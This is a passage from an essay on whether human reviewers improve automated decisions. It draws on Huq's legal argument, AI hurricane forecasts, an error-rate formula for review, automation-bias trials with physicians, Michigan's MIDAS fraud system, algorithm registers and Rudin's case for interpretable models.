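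One algorithm's success is weak evidence that another will succeed. *Psychological AI*, a paper on algorithms that borrow from human psychology, points out that COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment behind that claim and got nearly the same result, but found that algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. The original experiment gave its participants this immediate feedback, which judges rarely get.

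### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq draws on this kind of evidence to consider several possible grounds for a right to a human decision, and finds that none supports a general right. He argues that a human is always involved somewhere, because people choose the data and the goal of every system. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to have a human act after the system has classified someone, as the clerk does.

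If people make more mistakes than the system, accuracy is a poor reason for adding a person. Huq also does not think the state owes everyone a reasoned human judgment, since courts and officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He accepts that automation can give governments and large companies more power over individuals, but doubts that individuals acting separately could correct this by demanding a human.

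Huq's main example of what human discretion can do is criminal sentencing. The US federal sentencing guidelines work like a very simple algorithm, in which a judge uses a table to find the range of months for the offence and the defendant's record. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, and differences between judges then grew sharply. One study Huq cites found that they doubled, and that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could get six months more. Some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq concedes that whether a difference between sentences is unjust depends on why we punish, but he doubts that the judges were using their discretion to fit sentences to offenders.

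The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, which he takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor, who lived in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check mixed her up with other people. A conscientious official checked the result and found the mistake. It seems obvious that everyone in Taylor's position should have access to such an official.

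Huq replies that people whom the system refused correctly, whom he calls "Elizabeth Taylors", will appeal too. Suppose a housing office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of the 100 appeal, and so do 150 of the others. The official who reviews the appeals correctly reverses 40 of the 50 wrongful refusals but also reverses 45 of the 150 correct ones. The appeals raise the number of wrong decisions from 100 to 105, and the office has also paid for the hearings. Huq borrows the term "undue process" for a safeguard that does more harm than good. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, a shorter statement of his argument, adds that appeals may come largely from wealthy people, such as parents contesting low grades that their children deserved.

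The result depends on the numbers and on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the official believed only 15 of the 150, appeals would reduce the total to 75 mistakes. If wrongly refusing someone a home is twice as bad as wrongly granting one, appeals are worthwhile even with the original numbers, because they remove 40 wrongful refusals and add 45 wrongful grants.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The system must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual performance standards, and must respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. "Well-calibrated" therefore means more than that events forecast at 12% happen 12% of the time. If the system fails these requirements, the remedy is to repair it for everyone, using audits and tests. Under this right, Taylor could complain that a defective system had classified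 her, but a mistake in her case would not by itself prove the system defective.

Huq admits that the details need more work, and industry standards may be low. He also limits the argument to governments, so it applies to a bank only by analogy. According to *A Right to a Better Decision* in The Regulatory Review, he wants better decisions, whether from humans or machines. On that reading, a government would have to keep its officials wherever they decide better than machines.

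### Hurricanes in 2026

The Meehl, Grove and bail studies tested older models that were far less capable than today's. Hurricane forecasting offers a current comparison, in which experts and a machine forecast the same storms and everyone soon sees which forecast was closer.

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in June 2025. That season, Google DeepMind's model was the best of 11 and beat the center's official forecast, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones. In the 2026 season up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storms' tracks better than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days, but only matched it on storm strength, according to the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry in Local 10's *The AI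 hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

The center's specialists could consult DeepMind's model when they wrote the official forecast, yet the model alone predicted tracks more accurately. This result is evidence against the assumption that adding an expert always improves a forecast.

Part of the explanation is that the center wants its forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A model's forecast can swing every six or 12 hours, and a county cannot order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it at lunchtime. Forecasters therefore adjust the official forecast gradually, knowing that this makes it somewhat less accurate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts jumped around. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center who compiled the figures, thought the official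 forecast had settled on the right track sooner. This is a stronger argument for steady forecasts than for human forecasters, however, because a programmer could also smooth the model's output.

There are other reasons to keep the specialists. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP that an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data" to work out a storm's current structure (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Specialists also judge which models suit a particular storm and blend them. For Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October, DeepMind predicted the right stretch of coast while conventional models at first pointed towards Louisiana. But the center's blend predicted the storm's strength better (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). The center also still relies on people, not DeepMind,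 to turn the forecast into warnings about the dangers in each place.

So even here, the machine's advantage is in the forecast. A hurricane forecast is also easier to test than a lending model, because the prediction doesn't affect the hurricane's path and there are no selective labels. Solove and Matsumi (2024) say that numbers may capture the weather well, but that human lives are far more complex.

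### What the model does not know

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of a fact that should override a formula. An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would ignore the equation, because it does not account for broken legs.

The clerk might see similar evidence, such as a letter confirming that the applicant will start a job on Monday at twice the salary. Meehl accepted that people should override the formula in such cases but thought them rare. A broken leg is easy to verify and almost certainly rules out the trip, whereas a clerk's feeling that an applicant seems dependable is neither easy to verify nor close to conclusive. People who find exceptions too often will lose the formula's advantage. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations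 and Human Discretion* that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Huq proposes adding missing facts to the data. If applicants often have new jobs, the bank can add a question about this to the form. That works for facts that come up regularly, but no form can cover everything that could happen to a person.

Solove and Matsumi object more broadly that automated decisions rely heavily on what an organisation can count, and that leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. A bank that once asked why an applicant missed three payments, and heard about a dying parent, now just counts the missed payments. The model may predict default well without the explanation, but the bank no longer asks whether the applicant deserves another chance. Solove and Matsumi concede that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output, so their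 objection is a better reason to leave some decisions entirely to people than to have people review a machine's decisions.

### One flaw in every case

Different clerks make different mistakes, so an applicant wrongly rejected by one can try another branch. If the bank's model wrongly treats people who recently moved house as risky, it does so at every branch, every day. If other banks buy the same model, the applicant may not get a loan anywhere.

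The sentencing guidelines had a flaw of this kind. For years they treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, and the long sentences fell mostly on Black defendants. Judges across the country applied this unjust ratio consistently. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed that judges could depart from the ratio because they disagreed with it. They had that discretion only because the guidelines were no longer binding, a change that also made sentences less uniform.

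Supporters of automation reply that a flaw in one system is easier to repair than the habits of a hundred people. Lowry's article gives the example of the European weather centre's AI model, which predicted storm tracks well but predicted storm strength worse than a forecast based on past averages would have. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error in strength by two-thirds in tests on the previous year's storms. They could do this because somebody measures the strength of every storm. A lender that wrongly refuses people who have moved house may never discover its mistake, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

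### Who chooses what counts as better

The bail study's two results come from the same forecasts. A city could use them to reduce crime, jail fewer people, or do some of both, depending on where it sets the threshold, like the bank's 10%. A court that "lets the algorithm decide" therefore leaves the most important choice to whoever sets the threshold, who should be accountable to the public.

Huq agrees with much of this. He holds that machines should not make decisions with an ethical component, at least for the foreseeable future, or decisions for which nobody can measure what matters. His example of the latter is teacher evaluation, where critics say there is no good measure of what a teacher contributes. He also accepts that greater accuracy will not settle the choice between incompatible definitions of fairness, and says that many of the systems governments use are highly flawed.

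These exceptions could cover many decisions. If a lender should consider hardship as well as the forecast, each refusal involves a moral judgment, which by Huq's account a machine should not make.

### The person wrongly refused

The background check makes fewer mistakes than officials would, but that is little comfort to Catherine Taylor. Huq points out that the law already tolerates errors in individual cases. Criminal courts convict people on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is less than certainty, so they accept that they will sometimes convict the innocent. But those courts also let a convicted person appeal, and they don't treat the overall accuracy of convictions as an answer to someone who was wrongly convicted.

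Huq objects to giving each person a right to a human review, because the reviewer may add errors, but he does not object to checking systems after the fact. The likelihood of added errors depends on what the reviewer has to find out. An official can establish with a birth certificate and a few phone calls that Taylor is not the person in the criminal record, but a clerk who suspects that an applicant's true risk is 8% instead of 12% has nothing comparable to check. An appeal limited to errors of fact would have helped Taylor and given the Elizabeth Taylors far fewer grounds for argument. It would not help the applicant, though, if the income, debts and payment history in the file are all correct.

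## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

In the housing example, reviewing the appeals left the office with more mistakes than before. This can happen with any reviewer. Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overturn a share *f* of the results that were right. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

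The left-hand term covers the errors that reviewers missed, and the right-hand term covers those they added. With *e* at 5%, the system gets 50 of every 1,000 decisions wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the errors (*c* = 50%) correct 25. If they also overturn 3% of the 950 correct decisions, they add 28 or 29 errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 5.35%.

Review lowers the error rate only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the probability that a reviewer overturns a wrong result, and *f* is the probability that a reviewer overturns a correct one. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, reviewers must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. This ratio must exceed 19 at an error rate of 5%, and 99 at 1%. A clerk who reduces errors when reviewing a poor model's decisions can therefore increase them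 when reviewing a better model's, even while working just as carefully.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If correcting an error does twice as much good as adding one does harm, the required ratio at 5% drops from 19 to 9.5. The formula also requires a definition of error. A refusal based on a misread payslip is clearly an error, but a refusal based on a sound 12% forecast doesn't become one just because the applicant would have repaid.

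### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias lowers *c*. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the monitoring of instruments. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer that was meant to alert them to problems but sometimes didn't. They noticed 59% of the problems it missed, while students who had only the gauges noticed 97% of the same problems. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a simulator, shutting down an engine after a false fire warning although their other instruments showed nothing wrong.

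Human reviewers miss errors partly because their attention is limited. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about.

Experienced reviewers catch more of a system's errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

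Reviewers can also make the opposite error and reject good output, which raises *f*. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. The same reviewer can accept some of a system's wrong outputs and reject some of its correct ones.

### The European Commission's experiment

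Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission found both faults in an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring and lending decisions. They report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". The applicants did two tasks, one standing in for work and the other for a loan. In the first, they added up numbers for five minutes. In the second, they received 100 tokens, which an investment turned into 300, and chose how many to give back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

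Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money based on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic model as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals working without AI somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair model showed no such preference, and those using the generic model discriminated against women. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality.

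Yet the professionals also ignored much of the advice. Even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice. Instead, they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

The experiment is limited because it used an adding task instead of a real job, the stakes were a few euros, and the models were trained on data from only 528 people. The professionals also saw only the six facts about each applicant that the generic model used. They could not phone a former employer or ask for a payslip, so they had little to add except their own preferences. A clerk who sees only the model's inputs would be in the same position unless they also had access to the applicant.

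### Staff who overrode real systems

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score from 1 to 20, along with other information, to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a software fault fed the model some wrong inputs, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the scores that staff should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

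This is some of the best evidence for human review, because the cases were real and nobody had told the staff to expect errors. The staff had heard what the caller said, information the model did not have. But the study counts a score as wrong if the model would have produced a different one from the correct data, so it does not show whether staff also notice when a properly calculated score is wrong about a family.

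Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm, and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. An average for all judges would hide this group, and a rule that gave every judge the same discretion would not distinguish them from the rest.

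Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rougher comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MIDAS system decided some fraud cases by itself and others with some staff involvement. After a public outcry, the agency reviewed the findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the fully automated findings were wrong 93% of the time. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported a lower error rate for cases with staff involvement, 6,872 of 14,454 (48%), though that review was not yet complete.

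The completed review covered 62,784 cases. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those, according to a Michigan small-business association (SBAM, *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*). The agency reversed about 44,000 cases in all (Associated Press, *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases*, 2017), which implies that it reversed roughly 44% of the cases the computer had not decided alone.

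| Stage of the agency's review | Computer alone: findings reversed | Some staff involvement: findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Early results, 2016 and May 2017 | 93% of about 22,000 | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| Completed review, August 2017 | 85% of 40,195 | Roughly 44% of about 22,600 |

An accusation was therefore about half as likely to be wrong if staff had taken part, but almost half of those accusations were still wrong. It is unclear how much of the difference was due to staff, because the agency did not assign cases at random and staff may have received stronger ones. The figures also leave out anyone whom staff cleared before the agency made a finding of fraud. If 85 of every 100 suspicions that reached staff were false, staff would have had to clear about 73 of those 85, and no real fraudsters, to bring the error rate down to 44%. That would be impressive, but if staff received stronger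 cases to begin with, they may have caught very few errors.

According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), staff involvement also included contact with the claimant. A claimant can explain why two records disagree, which a fraud model cannot determine by itself.

### Combining people and AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people who used AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, was better alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision. Adding AI tended to help when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to hurt when the AI was better, as the formula would predict for a system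 with few errors.

The systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's, and few were language models. Trials with language models began soon afterwards, mostly in medicine, where researchers can write a case with a known diagnosis and score the answers. In an early trial from 2024, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians.

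One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use the tool. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore adapted GPT-4 to compare its diagnoses with the clinician's, point out disagreements and criticise each suggestion. They tested it with 70 clinicians on the same kind of written cases. Those who used only conventional resources scored 75%, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not reliably different from either assisted group's score.

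Better design removed most of the gap between assisted clinicians and the AI, but the clinicians still did not outperform the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from this trial and two earlier ones. The AI's advice also made clinicians' answers worse in some cases, which average scores do not show. When clinicians revised their own answers after seeing the AI's, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

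### When the advice is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether errors in AI recommendations harm physicians' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

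Physicians who received correct recommendations scored 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

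The trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the gap is the missing benefit of good advice. A system that is wrong half the time is also unrealistic. But the physicians had on average more than 12 minutes per case and recent training in this very problem, far better conditions than most employers would offer a clerk.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) instead used errors that a system made on its own. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, first alone. They then saw the answer of a language model called CORA, with passages from medical guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

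The published counts also make it possible to fill in the formula, treating the physicians as CORA's reviewers:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **CORA right (644 answers)** | 577 | 67 |
| **CORA wrong (92 answers)** | 31 | 61 |

CORA's error rate (*e*) was 12.5%. The physicians reached the right answer in 34% of the cases where CORA was wrong (*c*) and a wrong one in 10.4% of the cases where it was right (*f*), so the error rate after "review" was 17.4%. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but giving them the final say led to more errors than CORA made on its own. With these values of *c* and *f*, reviewers would improve only a system that is wrong in more than about 24% of cases.

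CORA was also far from the best system available. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a clinic can install on its own computers. The same set-up with GPT-5 answered 93% of a larger set of such questions correctly, which leaves a reviewer even less room to improve on its answers. The physicians resisted CORA's wrong advice in 31 of the 48 cases where their first answer was right, but they resisted much less often when they thought the cited passages supported its answer. However, they had no patient to examine, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without CORA.

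Another difficulty is that people and machines often make the same mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family physicians in Spain conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but the physicians could see its suggestions in only some. Seeing the suggestions raised the share of consultations in which the physician's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%.

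When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who could not see it. The difference may be due to chance, and at least one researcher is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. But a case can mislead physicians who never see the assistant's suggestion, as the 38.8% rate shows, so eliminating automation bias would not bring *c* anywhere near 100%.

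Results were better in lung pathology, where specialists can examine the tissue themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which the model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12, a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy as a result. That is at most one in ten of the wrong predictions, but the count excludes cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

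### Good advice that nobody follows

Most of these trials used written or simulated cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 working clinics in Kenya, with 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) and 9,691 patients. Here the AI checked the officer's work, reading the notes during the visit and showing a green, yellow or red signal that the officer was free to ignore.

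Treatment failed within 14 days for about 2% of patients, with or without the AI. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but officers with the AI wrote better notes and treatment plans. An expert panel examined 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6%.

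Staff in these clinics made the final decisions and often did not use the good advice available to them, much like the professionals in the Commission's experiment. Automation bias was therefore not the main problem. Busy staff may also see an alert differently from a panel that reads the file later, for example because a patient refused a test.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes another trial with real patients, in which a chatbot prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers could hardly tell physicians' notes written with this help from those written without it, and concluded that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. The notes would also look alike if the physicians had mostly ignored the chatbot.

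The evidence on paperwork, which is closer to the clerk's job, is thinner. A court can issue a default judgment against someone who never responded to a claim if the claimant's documents meet certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked these requirements with and without an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. Across 204 cases, people with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate, and they were much better at rejecting claims with major defects. However, the assistant helped people check a claimant's documents, which is easier than finding out whether an AI's own forecast is wrong.

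### When review helped

Reviewers did best when they had information that the system lacked. The Allegheny staff had listened to the caller, the Michigan staff had contacted the claimant, and the best bail judges apparently used facts missing from the algorithm. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had no such information. People also defer to a machine more when its answer is harder to verify, according to research that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises.

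The independent information can come from other machines. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in using AI worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. If the light is that informative, an organisation could also use it to automatically select the doubtful cases and send only those to a person.

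The trials give little support to asking reviewers to form their own view first, a popular remedy that Green mentions. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, all the physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and still gave up correct answers. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did slightly better overall than those who answered first, and 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The clinicians who answered first also influenced the AI, whose analysis was meant to be independent. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did.

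Time seems necessary but not sufficient for catching errors. *AI Consilium* mentions a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 gave better answers about patient care but took longer. The Pakistani physicians had plenty of time and still accepted planted errors.

Feedback has the weakest direct evidence. After the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of the professionals, who said they could not judge the AI or themselves without learning how their decisions turned out, and that they wanted guidance on when to override. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. This could plausibly help, since people in Lin and colleagues' experiments did worse without feedback. But none of the trials above gave reviewers months of results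 on their own overrides and then measured whether *c* rose or *f* fell.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing evidence is a randomised trial in a working bank or benefits office. The Kenyan clinics show that a busy service can run one. The system would record its result for every case, and chance would then assign the case to one of three groups:

- The result takes effect without review, and the person can object afterwards.
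- A clerk reviews it under ordinary conditions, with thirty seconds and the system's output on the screen.
- A clerk reviews it with twenty minutes, evidence that the system has not seen, authority to override, and regular feedback on earlier overrides.

Investigators would establish the right answer for each case without knowing which group it was in. They would need about 6,700 cases in each group to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 4% one by the usual statistical standards. The bank with 400 refusals a day would have enough cases after about ten weeks.

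Investigators could find out whether review helps without the expense of thoroughly investigating 20,000 files. Since the system's own result is on record, a reviewer can change the error rate only by overturning that result. Investigators could check only the overrides and subtract the errors that reviewers added from those they corrected. At the rates given at the start of this section, they would check about 54 files in every 1,000. They would also have to check some confirmed files to estimate how many errors the reviewers missed.

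Factual errors, such as a wrong income or a mistaken identity, would be the easiest to study. The bank would also have to lend to a random sample of refused applicants to find out whether clerks can recognise good borrowers whom the model rejects.

If the third group had fewer errors than the first, people could evidently oversee this system, and the remaining question would be whether 17 clerks are worth the money. If not, Green's doubts about human ability would seem right even under good conditions. If the second group did worse than the first, a law that accepts such a review would make decisions worse. None of these results would be permanent. If an update cut the system's error rate from 5% to 1%, the bank would have to repeat the trial, because to avoid adding errors the same clerks would need to be 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one, instead of 19 times.

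## Can the reasons for a decision be made visible?

A clerk who sees only "12%" on a screen can hardly tell whether the forecast is wrong. Showing the reasons behind an output might help the clerk check it and the applicant object to it. It is fairly easy to show that a system is in use, with a public list, and how it works in general, with a good description. Most of the disagreement is about explaining individual results.

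### Public registers

An algorithm register is a website where public bodies describe the systems they use, including each system's purpose and data. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), which also cites a count of 34 registers in the EU. Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. Tessono and Guha (2026) report that it covers over 400 AI systems in more than 40 federal institutions.

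In November 2021, the UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template with a public collection of completed records. The standard was voluntary at first but, according to the government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, is now mandatory for all government departments and for other central public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions that affect them.

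By spring 2026 the UK collection held 125 records. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that departments met a target to publish a record for every tool in scope that they had identified by March 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, which run many of the services people deal with. It also depended on departments recognising their own tools as in scope. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) adds that no law sets a deadline for reporting changes to a tool and the rules specify no consequences for failing to comply.

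The Dutch register is larger and easier to check for gaps. According to a government letter to parliament, it had 675 entries at the start of 2025. By 5 June 2026 it had about 1,450. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) classes 41 of these as high-risk AI systems and 653 as "impactful" algorithms. It also lists all 342 municipalities. Roughly four in ten had published no entries, including Maastricht and Zwolle, while Amsterdam had published 69. Only two of the 25 regional health services had published any.

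That is still an improvement. Privacy-Web's *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter* reports that when the register reached 1,000 entries in 2025, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found that more than half of the municipalities were missing. Only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The authority wants registration to become a legal duty. In February 2026, it added that smaller organisations often lag behind because they have little capacity to manage new technology.

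A municipality with no entries in a register may use no algorithms worth listing. Without an independent list of the systems in use, nobody can calculate how complete the register is. A rising number of entries may reflect more software as well as more openness.

None of these registers would include the bank. The AI Act's public EU database of high-risk systems should eventually cover credit-scoring models, although systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section. But an entry would not tell our applicant that the bank had used the model on their application. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, which leaves them with no reason to search a register. Direct notice from the bank, which Article 26 of the AI Act will require, would help the applicant more. Registers are better suited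 to journalists, researchers and members of parliament who want to know what the state is doing.

### A model simple enough to read

Suppose the bank's model uses only two facts about each applicant, income and length of credit history. The whole model then fits into a small table of forecasts:

| | Typical income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| **Typical credit history** | 6% | 9% |
| **Short credit history** | 8% | 12% |

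With a limit of 10%, the bank refuses only people who have both a low income and a short history, as our applicant does. Anyone, including a clerk, a judge or the applicant, can read this rule from the table and argue about whether it is a sensible way to lend.

Real credit models may use dozens of facts and combine them in ways that no table could show. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that this complexity is often unnecessary. She objects to the usual practice of building a model nobody can read and then adding a second program to explain it. The explanation can't match the model perfectly, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in the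 other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

Rudin's second argument is that simple models are often just as accurate when each column of the data already means something, such as income or number of arrears. Three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, the risk tool in the *Loomis* case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box for home-equity loans and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable model instead and found it about as accurate as the best black boxes the team could build. She thinks such models usually exist because a typical dataset allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. However, finding a simple model can take a lot of computing and expertise, and a company that sells secret scores has little incentive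 to look.

Readable models also make errors in the data easier to contest. After a parole board turned him down, Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, found a wrong answer on the form used to calculate his high COMPAS score. He could not show how much the answer had mattered because the company that made COMPAS kept the weights secret. An applicant whose income the bank had recorded wrongly could use the table above to show that the forecast should have been 8%.

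Critics usually reply that complex models are sometimes more accurate, and that with less accurate models more people are wrongly refused or given loans they cannot repay. Rudin's argument is weaker for photographs, speech and free text, where the raw data has no meaningful columns and large neural networks do far better than any model a person could read. There is evidence against her argument even in lending. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess compared the two approaches on consumer-credit data and found that complex models did better than fully transparent ones, both for the lender and by the regulator's standards, provided that the regulator checked the specific things it worried about, such as differences between racial groups. Regulation based on a general-purpose summary of the model worked less well.

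Rudin asks for a readable model unless somebody shows that it is less accurate. A bank could test this by training both kinds of model on the same past loans and comparing them on later ones. Suppose each would approve 8,000 loans a year, with a default rate of 4% under the complex model and 4.2% under the simple one. The simple model would then lead to 16 more defaults a year. With the earlier figures, replacing a repaid loan with a default costs the bank 10,000 euros, so the simple model would cost it 160,000 euros a year. The bank or its regulator could then decide whether a model that everybody can read is worth that much.

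### Dividing six points between two factors

If the bank keeps its complex model, it needs another way to explain an individual forecast. The most common method takes the difference between this applicant's forecast and a typical applicant's, then divides it among the facts that caused it. Our applicant's forecast is 12% and a typical applicant's is 6%, so there are six percentage points to explain.

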